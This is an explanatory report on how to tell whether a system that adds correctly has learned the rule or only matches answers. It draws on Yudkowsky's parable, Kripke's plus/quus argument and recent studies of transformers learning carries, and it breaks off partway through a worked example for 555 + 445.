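# Associative and semantic models: telling a system that matches answers from one that has learned the rule

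## What is the difference between matching answers and having learned the rule?

An associative model uses learned links to map features of its input to outputs, without carrying out the rule that generates the correct answers. A semantic model carries out the rule internally, so its answers follow what the symbols stand for and extend to new inputs. The two can be impossible to tell apart on familiar inputs. For example, one person may have memorized that 47 + 38 is 85, while another adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1 and adds it to 4 and 3. Both write 85, but only the second person's method also works for 4,738 + 3,847.

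Addition is a convenient example because its rule is exact, it has infinitely many possible inputs, and anyone can check a wrong sum digit by digit to find the error.

The extreme associative model is a lookup table, a stored list of inputs with their answers. It gives the right answer for every input on the list and either no answer or a guess for any other. A heuristic is a shortcut that handles more inputs with less storage. It gives the right output for many inputs and a wrong one for the rest, which form an identifiable group. For example, someone who adds each column separately and ignores the carries will get 23 + 45 right (68) but 27 + 45 wrong (62 instead of 72), and will make the same mistake on every other sum that needs a carry.

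Many of the systems in dispute are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Researchers train a network by running example inputs through it and adjusting the weights so that its outputs move closer to the known answers. They then score it on a held-out test, a set of similar examples not used in training.

A test on held-out examples exposes a pure lookup table. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) includes such a table as a control for addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, returning to 0 after 112. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible addition problems. The table stored the answers to 3,830 of them and was tested on the other 8,939. It had no entries for these, so it answered 0 every time and got 79 right, or 0.884 percent, which is the chance rate.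 A network that does well on held-out problems is therefore more than a table of its training examples, though it may still be a subtler kind of associative model.

### The parable of artificial addition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, illustrated this distinction with a parable in *Artificial Addition* (2007). The people of his imagined world can count and add sheep but don't know how they do it. Their pocket calculators hold a giant table of facts of the form "Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen", which experts have typed in by hand for numbers from zero to one hundred. Anyone who enters "two hundred plus two hundred" sees "Error: Outrange". Some engineers specialize in the numbers between twenty and thirty. The best of them expect to wait at least a hundred years for a calculator that adds as well as a twelve-year-old.

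People have many plans for building a machine that can add, but none of these plans involves finding out what addition is. Some people want to store more facts until real addition appears. Others want a machine that learns the relations between numbers from sets of apples, as children do, or one that understands language well enough to collect its sums from the Web. Still others favor evolution, brain scans, neural networks or sheer computing power.

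Yudkowsky was criticizing the artificial intelligence research of his day. He warned readers to be wary of assertions they could not regenerate from their own knowledge, and of working around a confusion instead of clearing it up. Another lesson, which he mentions only in passing, bears more directly on arithmetic. A computer chip can add two large numbers because it handles them as ordered structures of 32 bits. In the calculators' table, "twenty-one" is a label with no parts, so the entry for twenty-one plus sixteen doesn't help with twenty-one plus seventeen.

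In a sequel, *Truly Part Of You* (2007), Yudkowsky turned the first moral into a test of whether a person or machine could regenerate a piece of knowledge after losing it. A calculator that loses its entry for 7 + 6 can't recover it until a human types it back in. A person who adds by columns can forget any particular two-digit sum and work it out again. The essay adds that "the deeper the deletion, the stricter the test". If the same person also forgets that 7 + 8 is 15, the column method won't recover it, though counting on fingers would.

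*The world where LLMs are possible* (2023), a reply to Yudkowsky, points out that several of the plans he mocked in the parable fairly describe how large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, came about. Developers trained them on a huge body of text from the internet, and the models turned out to perform well on a wide range of intellectual tasks. The reply argues that the metaphor is at fault, because language and induction (getting from particular cases to a general rule) are parts of intelligence but not of arithmetic. A route through language may therefore lead to intelligence even if it is an absurd way to build a calculator.

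In 2023 one could still add to this reply that LLMs were not very good at calculation. But in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked twelve leading models to add pairs of whole numbers of up to twenty digits, and the models got between 73.8 and 99.8 percent of the sums right. Training on text from the Web did produce machines that add, at least in the sense that they usually give the correct sum.

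One of Yudkowsky's premises still holds, and the reply restates it: a collection of facts that fit a rule is different from the rule. Getting from the facts to the rule takes induction, which on the older view the builders would have had to put into the machine themselves. Training on text evidently supplies some of it. A parable can't settle whether training supplied enough for addition, because that depends on what particular machines do with particular sums.

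### How large the table would have to be

A complete table of answers needs an entry for every ordered pair of numbers. With leading zeros allowed, there are 10^d numbers of d digits, so the table needs 10^d × 10^d = 10^(2d) entries. Because order does not matter, storing each pair only once cuts this roughly in half, from 10,000 to 5,050 for two-digit numbers, but adding a digit to both numbers still multiplies the table's size by about 100.

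Column addition needs only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 facts about single columns, one for each combination of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. Each fact gives the digit to write down and the carry to pass to the left. The procedure starts at the right, applies the fact for that column, moves one column to the left with the carry, and repeats until the digits run out.

| Digits in each number | Entries in a complete table | Local facts for column addition | Passes through the loop |
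|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 200 | 2 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 3 |
| 20 | 10^40 | 200 | 20 |
| 32 | 10^64 | 200 | 32 |

A model could add two-digit numbers using either a table of answers or the rule, so a perfect score on them is no evidence against a table. At twenty digits, a complete table is impractical, as is a training set large enough to fill it. The experiments in *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) used numbers of up to 32 digits and 20,000 training sums, which is about two in every 10^60 of the possible pairs. A model that correctly answers new sums from such a range cannot be recalling them. This also applies to the language models that Yan and colleagues tested, since their range holds more than 10^38 pairs.

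The loop matters as much as the facts. For 90 of the 100 pairs of digits, the digits alone decide whether a carry leaves the column. The other ten pairs sum to 9, so a carry leaves their column only if one arrives from the right. A run of such columns is called a carry chain. With a carry chain, changing one digit of the input by 1 can change every digit of the answer. For example, 5,555 + 4,444 is 9,999, but 5,555 + 4,445 is 10,000.

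### Lookups on both sides

A semantic system can also look answers up, as people do many times in column addition, so lookup alone doesn't distinguish it from an associative one. Most adults who write 5 and carry 1 for 7 + 8 recall that the sum is 15, and they would be slow if they had to derive it.

The IBM 1620, a computer of the 1960s, did the same thing in hardware. According to its manual (IBM, 1965), it kept the sums of single digits in 100 positions of its memory, at addresses 00300 to 00399. To add 52 to 185, it attached the units digits, 5 and 2, to the prefix 003, went to address 00352 and found a 7. The tens digits, 8 and 5, led to address 00385, which held a 3 with a mark for a carry. The number 52 has no hundreds digit, so the machine supplied a 0, which the carry turned into a 1. This led to address 00311, which held a 2, so the answer was 237. Because the carry went into the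 address before the lookup, the table needed only 100 entries instead of 200. The numbers could be as long as the memory allowed. A basic addition took 160 microseconds plus 80 more for each digit, so the time grew with the number of digits, as it does in a loop.

The 1620 counts as a semantic model of addition because its process was consistent with what the digits stand for. An 8 in the tens column was eight tens, and ten of those made a hundred. The term doesn't imply that the machine had any notion of sheep or was conscious.

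IBM warned its users not to alter the addition table, because wrong entries could produce wrong arithmetic. How many sums a wrong entry affects depends on the kind of system. In a complete table of two-digit sums, one wrong entry makes one sum in 10,000 wrong. In a system that works column by column from 200 local facts, one wrong fact affects many more. If the digit to write for 7 + 8 when no carry arrives is wrong, the system gets all 100 two-digit sums with a 7 over an 8 in the units column wrong, along with 55 more that have the same pair in the tens column and no carry coming in, and infinitely many longer sums. Both systems look up stored facts, but the second uses a procedure to decide when each fact applies, and it uses that fact in every sum that needs it.

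### Other names for the same contrast

"Associative" and "semantic" have no fixed usage. Yan and colleagues write of "pattern matching" and "rule learning", and define rules as "generalizable algorithms that apply consistently across all valid inputs". They contrast "semantic or associative reasoning" with carrying out a procedure, so they group "semantic" with association, whereas this report uses it for having learned the rule. Earlier work in artificial intelligence also used "semantic" for associations. A "semantic network" was a web of links between labels, and the computer scientist Drew McDermott, whom Yudkowsky cites, complained that a node marked HAPPINESS had nothing inside it except its suggestive English name. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) uses "rule recovery" for what a model has failed to do when it fits its examples by memorizing them.

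Another common pair of terms is "memorization" and "generalization". In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) measure both in one network. They train it on examples that mostly follow a rule, with random labels on the rest. Memorization error is the share of the random labels that the trained network fails to reproduce, and generalization error is its error rate on new inputs that follow the rule. A network with enough spare capacity can keep both low. This matters because some things have no rule to learn. It is better to learn how to add than to store every sum, as Farné and colleagues remark, but the name of the capital of France has to be stored. Similarly, an English speaker can use a rule to form "jumped" but has to memorize "went".

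*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that matching is often the better method, because everyday questions about cause and effect are open-ended and their answers depend on details that an abstract model would leave out. It also grants that an abstract model is worthwhile when the problem is well defined. Addition is very well defined, so this defence of matching does not apply to it.

### From table to procedure

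In practice, systems fall on a range from the complete table to the complete procedure, though all these pairs of words suggest that a system must be one or the other.

A patchwork of heuristics is the mechanism closest to the table. Many shortcuts each cover some of the inputs, and their combined weight determines the answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that the language models they examined do arithmetic this way, using "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". Unlike a table, a patchwork can answer sums that were never in its training data, but its reliability depends on whether the shortcuts cover the sum.

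Systems that have the local facts but lack the loop are closer to the procedure. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) points out that the 10,000 sums of two-digit numbers already contain all 200 local facts, so a learner who has seen them all has nothing new to memorize for three digits. Shintani trained a very small language model on exactly those sums. It got 92 percent of them right and almost none of the three-digit ones. We can't tell from the scores whether the network had stored the 200 facts separately, but they do show that having all of them in the training data was not enough for it to add three-digit numbers. An ordinary held-out test would have missed the problem, because when a random fifth of the two-digit sums is withheld from training, the remaining four fifths still contain every local fact.

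Only a system that has the complete procedure, both the facts and the loop, is a semantic model of addition in the full sense. Such a system can still make execution slips, which are errors in applying a rule it has. A tired clerk who knows how to add may drop a carry in the fifteenth column, for example, and such slips become more likely as the numbers get longer. Neither a wrong answer nor a right one therefore proves whether a system has the rule. The sharpest form of the difficulty with right answers is the plus/quus problem in philosophy, in which a deviant rule agrees with addition on every sum anyone has worked out so far.

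## Can correct answers alone show that a system has the rule?

No finite set of correct sums can prove that a system has the rule for addition, because any such set also fits infinitely many other rules. The philosopher Saul Kripke built an argument on this fact in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. Kripke was writing about what people mean by their words, but the same difficulty arises in testing a machine.

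### Plus and quus

Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus". Kripke defined it as follows:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her past sums fit quus as well as they fit plus. The sceptic asks which function her word "plus" stood for, and what fact about her made it that one. He does not doubt her memory or her arithmetic, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, and he agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125. Kripke grants that the quus hypothesis is "absolutely wild", but if it is false, some fact about her must make it false.

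She might reply that she learned to add by counting out x marbles, counting out y marbles, pushing the heaps together and counting the result. The sceptic answers that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which gives 5 for any heap made from two heaps if one of them held 57 or more. Explaining one rule by another therefore raises the same problem about the second rule.

Kripke's sceptic raises a harder problem than the one facing someone who tests a calculator. The tester assumes that the machine computes some definite function and wants to find out which. The sceptic denies that anything about a person, including everything in her head, settles which function she meant.

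Quus is contrived, but trained networks do compute functions of this general kind. For example, the answers from Shintani's small network mostly matched addition on the two-digit sums it was trained on, but diverged from it on three-digit sums.

### Replies to the sceptic

The most widely discussed reply appeals to dispositions. On this view, meaning addition by "plus" means being disposed to give the sum when asked, even if no one ever asks. The woman in the example would have said 125 if someone had asked her yesterday, so she meant addition.

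The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out Kripke's objections to the view that a speaker's dispositions determine what she means. Dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Dispositions also include systematic mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. On this view she is correctly computing another function, addition without carrying, when we want to say that she is adding badly. Finally, the meaning of "plus" should settle what she ought to answer, and a disposition is only a fact about what she would answer.

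The philosopher Simon Blackburn answered the point about finitude by comparing a person to a glass. An ordinary glass would break if someone dropped it on Alpha Centauri, even though it will never get there, and a person might likewise have a disposition to add numbers that she will never reach. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same sort of object, whereas a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would conclude that she has the potential to become world champion.

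As with the forgotten carries, a machine can produce the same wrong digit by making a slip while applying the right rule or by correctly applying a wrong rule. That one answer isn't enough to tell which happened.

Another reply is that plus is simpler than quus, which needs an extra clause about 57. Scientists often choose the simpler of two hypotheses when the data fit both. Kripke answered that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses only if there is some fact for them to be about, which the sceptic denies. The reply is more useful to a tester, who does assume such a fact. But it is still unreliable, because a rule that is simple for a person to state may not be the one a network learns most easily. For example, Shintani's network did not learn column addition, even though the rule can be written in a few lines.

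In machine learning, the closest counterpart of simplicity is an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour one rule over others that fit its examples equally well. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, ask where a bias toward the right rule would come from. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can in principle carry out any procedure that a computer can, but that does not mean they will learn the right one from examples.

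Kripke, in an answer he attributed to Wittgenstein, gives up the search for a fact inside the person. A community may say that Jones means addition if her answers agree with everyone else's often enough, especially in simple cases, and if her mistakes look like slips in the usual procedure, unlike answering 5 to 68 + 57. This practice is useful, for instance, when people want a grocer who will count out five apples as they would. Boghossian and others object that Kripke's answer undermines itself because it relies on a rule for when people may say that Jones means addition, even though, on this view, there are no facts about which rules anyone follows.

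Barman and colleagues point out that the answer is also difficult to apply to machines, because other people keep correcting a speaker, whereas a language model under test is only checked against a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with recorded answers. Moreover, a shared practice can settle which answers are correct without explaining what ability produces them.

### Tests on longer numbers

A tester can check for quus-like rules by using inputs that differ from the training examples, such as longer numbers. Barman and colleagues argue that these tests have the same limit as any others. In their version of the argument, the training examples replace the woman's past sums. Testing on more sums, whether of the same kind (held-out) or a different kind (out-of-distribution), still covers only a finite number of them. If a model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits also passes at 25 digits,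 a rule that gives wrong sums at 26 digits still fits all the evidence.

They also consider "learning in the limit", a theory about learners that may revise their guesses as examples keep arriving. Suppose a learner wants to know whether every number in an endless sequence is positive. It can assume that they all are and switch to "no" at the first counterexample. It will change its mind at most once and end up with the right answer. Barman and colleagues reply that this assumes "positive" keeps the same meaning as the sequence grows, which the sceptic disputes. Testers have a more ordinary worry. Until the learner sees a counterexample, it can't know whether one is coming, and someone who believes that a machine can add until it gets a sum wrong can't know whether a wrong answer is coming either.

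This argument is sound, but it applies to people as much as to models. No person has passed an infinite test either, so the argument gives no reason to credit people with the rule for addition and deny it to machines.

Quus can differ from plus anywhere, including beyond every number that anyone will ever test, so Kripke's argument is compatible with a perfect record. The plus/quus problem therefore doesn't predict a collapse on longer inputs, although Barman and colleagues say it does. They did observe collapses in the models they trained, but these are evidence about those particular models. As a remedy, they propose testing whether a model can form a general expression and apply a procedure repeatedly. Such tests can reveal more than a score on final answers, but they too cover only a finite number of cases.

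### Block's stored conversations

A tester can dismiss alternatives to the rule that are logically possible but physically impossible. The best-known example is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. It stores a sensible reply to everything that anyone could say in a conversation of limited length. When someone types a remark, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies, not only on whether they are sensible.

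Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates how much storage Block's list would need. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^100 = 10^400 possible strings of 100 words. A reply of 100 words takes about 1,300 bits, so the whole list takes about 10^403 bits. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Most strings of words are nonsense, and the list could leave them out, but even if only one string in 10^200 made sense, 10^200 entries would remain, still far more than the number of atoms.

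The count does not refute Block's point, since he needed only a machine that could conceivably exist. But a tester can conclude from it that any real machine that holds such conversations must produce its replies from something vastly smaller than the list.

The same reasoning applies to addition. There are 10^40 pairs of numbers with up to twenty digits. A table with 10^20 entries, far more than any existing computer could store, would cover only one in 10^20 of them. A few correct answers to random sums from this range therefore rule out a plain table.

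Correct answers do not rule out a patchwork of heuristics. Suppose a system adds correctly unless a carry has to pass through ten or more columns in a row. In a random twenty-digit sum, the chance that a given column produces a carry is at most about one half, and the chance that the next ten columns all sum to 9 is one in 10^10. Only ten of the twenty columns have ten more to their left, so the system fails on fewer than one random sum in a billion. A tester who tried a million random sums would almost certainly see no error. The sum 11,111,111,111 + 88,888,888,889 would reveal the fault, because the carry from the units column passes through ten columns that each sum to 9.

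### How much a run of correct answers proves

Statistics can put a number on what random tests show. Suppose that a system gets a share p of all the sums in some range wrong, and a tester draws N sums at random from that range. The chance that the system gets all N right is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After N correct answers and no errors, the tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 3/N. If the true rate were higher, a perfect run would happen less than 5 percent of the time. A single error among the N answers raises the bound to about 4.7/N.

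| Random sums, all correct | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong sums the bound still allows among 10^40 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 percent | 3 × 10^38 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent | 3 × 10^37 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 percent | 3 × 10^34 |

An error rate of 0.0003 percent is excellent for many practical purposes. But the bound measures reliability, and both a rule and a good patchwork can be reliable. A system that has the rule but sometimes misapplies it may even do worse on random sums than a patchwork that fails only on rare inputs.

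The bound also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. It doesn't cover twenty-one-digit numbers, and the test may not include easy sums. If every pair of numbers with up to twenty digits is equally likely, both numbers have twenty digits in 81 percent of cases, and the chance that both are below a million is one in 10^28. A machine that got only everyday sums wrong would almost certainly pass.

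### Choi's criterion: unlimited answers from a fixed description

Choi proposes measuring the difference between memorizing and knowing by a system's "intelligence density", log N / C. N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce (outputs that cannot be predicted from one another), and C is the length of its full description in bits. A system "knows" a domain such as addition if N grows without limit as the problems get larger while C stays the same.

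A lookup table fails because its description grows with the number of answers it stores. A table of all two-digit sums has 10,000 entries of about 8 bits each, so its density is log₂ 10,000 / 80,000, or about 0.00017. For three-digit sums, the density is about 0.000002. A program for column addition has a fixed length, however many digits the numbers have. There are N = 10^(2n) pairs of n-digit numbers, so log₂ N is about 6.6n, and the program's density keeps rising as n grows.

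Choi illustrates the criterion with a man who has a scratchpad and can only add single digits, with a carry. To multiply 3 by 4, he keeps adding 3 to a running total and 1 to a counter, and stops when the counter reaches 4. For 34 × 27, he breaks the numbers into digits, finds each partial product by repeated addition, shifts it to the correct place and adds it to the rest. Longer numbers take more steps and more paper, but no new rules. If he memorizes the multiplication table, he will work faster, and he still counts as knowing multiplication as long as he can fall back on the procedure.

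An electronic circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers does not "know" addition by this standard, even if it never makes a mistake, because a circuit for 64-bit numbers needs about twice as many parts. The IBM 1620 would meet the standard if its memory counts as a scratchpad, since it used the same 100 table entries for numbers of any length.

Choi argues, in response to Kripke, that meaning is always relative to a specified domain, and that the ambiguity disappears once someone fixes the domain. Fixing the domain determines which answers are correct, but not which function a given system computes on inputs nobody has tried.

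The criterion excludes Kripke's original quus, which has only 113 different outputs (0 to 112) however large the inputs become. But a variant that gives x + y when both numbers are below 57 and x + y + 1 otherwise would pass. It has a short description and unlimited outputs, so its density grows just as that of addition does. Someone who adds every column and ignores the carries would also pass. Choi accepts that density does not measure correctness, which has to be judged separately. The tester therefore still has the original problem of judging correctness for infinitely many inputs.

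As a practical test, Choi suggests choosing a problem too large for stored answers and checking whether each step follows from the one before by a short, regular rule. This is better than checking only final answers, but it still covers finitely many steps, and a quus-like rule could give a different result at the next one.

### He and Wu's criterion: what a system reads at each step

In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, He and Wu (2027) look instead at what information a system uses to decide what to do next. They call a quantity a "coordinate" if it keeps taking new values as the input gets longer, as a position or a count does. A "coincidence" is whether two things are the same, so its value is always yes or no, however long the input is.

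In column addition, the same 200 local facts (8 in binary) cover every step, however many columns came before. But if a system used the column number and was trained on only 40 columns, column 41 would give it a new value, and nothing in its training would determine what it does there.

He and Wu formalize this in a two-part theorem. If a system reads a coordinate while it answers, then for any training length there is a twin that behaves identically on everything in training and differently on some longer input. Quus is such a twin of plus, because it depends on the size of the numbers. The second part covers systems that read only coincidences, the current symbol, and finitely many kinds of internal states and memory records. Such a system can meet only finitely many situations, so it could be following only finitely many rules. Each wrong rule has a shortest input on which it gives a wrong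 answer, and N_teach is the length of the longest of these inputs. If such a system is correct on every input up to length N_teach, it is correct on every input its memory can hold.

N_teach depends on how many spare internal states the system has. Suppose the correct procedure needs 4 states and the system has 100. The system can use the extra states to count the input symbols, follow the correct procedure for up to 23 of them and give a wrong answer at 24. No test on inputs shorter than 24 symbols would detect the error. In general, a system with K states running a procedure that needs k can match that procedure on inputs up to length K/k − 2, rounded down, while following a quus-like rule. Systems with more working memory therefore need longer tests.

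He and Wu tested the idea on binary addition with a network attached to a memory they had designed to reveal only coincidences. They trained three copies of the network at each of several maximum lengths, then gave each copy 256 sums of two random hundred-bit numbers.

| Longest training input | Hundred-bit sums exactly right |
|---|---|
| 10 symbols | 0 percent |
| 20 symbols | 99.2 to 100 percent |
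| 40 symbols | 70.7 to 100 percent |

The networks trained on up to ten symbols did well at those lengths, and He and Wu calculate that nine symbols are enough for the correct procedure to meet every situation it ever will. Yet the networks had learned something else, which He and Wu call "a quus found by training". On long sums, they got 4 to 11 percent of the four lowest bits wrong and 37 to 49 percent of the bits beyond the twentieth, which is close to guessing. Training on up to twenty symbols nearly removed the quus. The theorem does not explain why twenty was enough, since the trained network has 256 units with continuous values and nobody has worked out its N_teach. Longer examples did not always help, as one of the networks trained on up to forty symbols got only 70.7 percent of the long sums right.

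He and Wu regard their theorem as an answer to Kripke, because small numbers cover every situation in a finite table, and that table is enough to tell plus from quus. The theorem settles the question for a tester who knows that the system is of the right kind and has few enough states, and who can check every input up to N_teach. But the tester gets that knowledge by examining how the system is built, so the correct answers are only part of the proof.

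Kripke also gave the sceptic a reply to the suggestion that a machine could embody addition. Real machines, he argued, are finite and break down, and what counts as a breakdown depends on what the designer meant the machine to do. The guarantee from He and Wu likewise holds only within the limits of the memory and assumes that the parts keep working as described.

An experimenter can use short inputs to check whether a system reads a coordinate. He and Wu gave some of their networks a running count of the steps and retrained them. They added up to 460 to the count, so that an input of at most 40 symbols came with the step numbers of a much longer one. Networks trained to reverse a string changed none of their answers and made no errors at length 500. Networks trained on modular arithmetic changed 33 to 55 percent of their answers, and their accuracy at length 500 was 29 to 67 percent. Networks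 trained on binary addition fell in between, changing 3 to 20 percent of their answers and getting 95.3 to 99.7 percent of the symbols right at length 500.

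## How can associations between digits produce mostly correct sums?

Associations can produce mostly correct sums because each digit of a sum usually depends on only a few digits of the input. For example, the hundreds digit of 312 + 425 is 7, and it would still be 7 if both units digits changed. A system that has learned links between small groups of digits makes mistakes only when a carry passes through more columns than those groups cover, which is rare in random sums.

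### The information in a single digit

Suppose we add two numbers with random digits and know only that the first number ends in 7. This doesn't help us predict the last digit of the sum. As the second number's last digit runs from 0 to 9, the sum's last digit runs through 7, 8, 9, 0, 1 and so on up to 6, and each value is equally likely.

A leading digit is more useful. If the first number begins with 9, its column produces a carry unless the second number begins with 0, so a carry is 90 percent likely. In longer numbers the likelihood rises to about 95 percent, because a carry from the column to the right can make 9 + 0 carry too. If the first number begins with 0, a carry is at most about 5 percent likely. One leading digit is therefore enough for a fair guess at whether the answer has an extra 1 at the front.

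Mutual information measures how much one quantity helps in predicting another. For two quantities X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values and p stands for probability. The result is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y, and it is zero if the two are independent. In a single column with no carry coming in, one input digit and the outgoing carry share about 0.28 bits, while the input digit and the last digit of the column's sum share none.

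That changes for someone who already knows the carry. If the first number ends in 7 and the last column produces a carry, the digit written there must be between 0 and 6. If there is no carry, it must be 7, 8 or 9. Conditional mutual information measures how much X helps predict Y when a third quantity, here the carry, is already known. A learner that relied on these correlations would start with the leading digit of the sum, which is itself a carry, and work to the right, whereas children learn to add columns from right to left.

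### Networks that learn the leading digit first

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) observed this backward order in small transformers. They trained networks of about 10.6 million weights on a million sums of four numbers from 0 to 999, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. Each digit was one token. During training, they measured how often each digit of the answer was wrong. The networks learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units.

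The researchers then reversed the answers, so that 1740 became 0471. This format should suit column addition, because the network writes the units first and can use them to work out the next carry. The networks still learned the thousands digit first, even though they now wrote it last, and they took longer to learn the task. They also learned the digits in the same order when the researchers reversed the input digits, scrambled the output digits in two other ways, or used a network about ten times as large. So did Pythia-1B, a language model already trained on ordinary text.

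Zhao and colleagues explain the order by mutual information. They prove that, in their random sums, the leading digit of an input number shares information with the thousands digit of the answer, while no single input digit shares any with the lower digits of the answer. An input digit helps to predict the answer digit in its own column once the carry out of that column is known. The contrast between the first and last digits of the answer is large when four numbers are added. The four add up to 1,548 on average if one of them begins with 0, and to 2,448 if it begins with 9. But knowing three of the four units digits gives no information about the last digit of the sum.

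The training records fit this account. The error fell sharply when the network's predictions came to share as much information with the input digits as the correct answers did, first for the thousands digit and later for the others. This timing is weak evidence of a cause, so the researchers also replaced the thousands digit in the reversed training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. After hundreds of thousands of training steps, the networks' error rate on the lower digits was still close to the 90 percent expected from guessing. The same thing happened when the researchers left the answers correct but gave the network no feedback on the thousands digit, so the random digits did not cause the failure.

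Learning the lower digits depended less on the other digits. Networks that wrote their answers in the ordinary order could learn the tens and units even when the hundreds digit was random, though it took them about five times as long. Networks that wrote their answers in reverse still learned the units when the tens digit was random.

Zhao and colleagues also treated each answer as a whole number and subtracted it from the correct sum. The errors formed a rough bell curve around zero that narrowed with training. Their plots run from −800 to 800 after the first one or two thousand steps, −100 to 100 after about 10,000, and −20 to 20 after about 60,000. The researchers compare the network to an approximation algorithm that improves with practice. But part of this pattern follows from the learning order alone. A network that gets the first two digits right and guesses the last two will never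 be off by more than 99, and small errors will be more common than large ones.

Models don't always learn the digits in that order. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers and found that it learned the units digit much faster than the others. They point out that this digit needs no carry. It also depends on just two input digits, compared with four in the main experiments by Zhao and colleagues. But the number of input digits can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues also found that the leading digit was learned first when they used two numbers. In another variant of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a network that could read the whole input in both directions learned the units before it had finished learning the tens.

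In *shattered compositionality*, a blog post about the experiments, Zhong (2026), a co-author of the paper, concludes that transformers are not rule learners unless they get carefully designed reasoning data. The experiments don't establish this, because the order in which a network learns the digits doesn't determine the method it ends up with. On sums in which every column produced the largest possible carry, such as 999 + 999, trained networks got 99.99 percent right with two numbers and 95.17 percent with four. These results show that networks can learn the digits from the wrong end and still handle carries well, but tests on numbers of up to three digits can't show whether the networks had learned a procedure that works at any length.

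### Guessing a carry from the next column

A language model that writes a sum from left to right, without intermediate steps, must write the leading digit before the digits that could affect it. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that such models use a shortcut, writing each digit by adding the digits in its column and guessing the incoming carry from only the next column to the right.

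This usually works because only the ten pairs of digits that sum to 9 need a carry from the column to the right to produce a carry of their own. Of the other 90 pairs, half always produce a carry and half never do. *The Confidence Shortcut* calls these "generate" and "kill" pairs.

For 147 + 293, the hundreds column gives 1 + 2 = 3. The tens column gives 4 + 9 = 13, which produces a carry whatever the units are, so the first digit is 4. For 147 + 255, which equals 402, the hundreds column again gives 3, but the tens column gives 4 + 5 = 9, which produces a carry only if the units do. The method doesn't use the units, so Baeumel and colleagues assume that the model picks a carry of 0 or 1 at random and writes 3 or 4 as the first digit with equal probability.

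They tested three open language models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. Mistral and Gemma write one digit at a time. Just before these two models wrote the hundreds digit, the researchers tried to read the answer's other digits from the models' internal activity. They could recover the units digit less than 24 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by guessing, but did notably better with the tens digit. Both models also had trouble with the hundreds digit when the tens column summed to 9, whether the units column produced a carry (246 + 155) or not (256 + 142). They did well when the tens column alone determined whether to carry into the hundreds.

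Llama-3 writes three digits in one token, so it could in principle consider more columns. But on sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, where a carry from the tens passes through the hundreds, it often got the thousands digit wrong, as a one-column lookahead would. The published version of *The Lookahead Limitation* reports the same limitation in models of different sizes.

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the method should get the first digit right in 97.4 percent of two-number sums. In their tests, Gemma scored 97.1 percent without a worked example in the prompt and 98.0 percent with one, while Mistral scored 94.6 and 97.5 percent. But the calculation treats the 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. The most common is 9, produced by one in ten pairs of digits, and accounting for this lowers the prediction to about 95 percent. Three of the four scores are higher than this,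 so the models probably resolved some of the carries that the method leaves to chance. The lookahead describes well where the models fail, but it isn't an upper limit on their accuracy, although Baeumel and colleagues treat it as one.

With more numbers to add, the carry can be larger than 1, and the digits in the next column are less often enough to determine it. For four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3, so a column is ambiguous if its total ends in 7, 8 or 9, which happens 30 percent of the time. Mistral and Gemma got the first digit wrong more often as the number of addends grew, roughly as the method predicts. With eight or more addends, they did somewhat worse than predicted, possibly because their training data contained few such sums.

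### A worked failure: 555 + 445

The method becomes easier to analyse if it always treats a 9 as "no carry" instead of choosing at random. On 555 + 445, it then works as follows:

| Digit to write | Its own column | Next column to the right | Guessed carry | Digit written | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | none | 5 + 4 = 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
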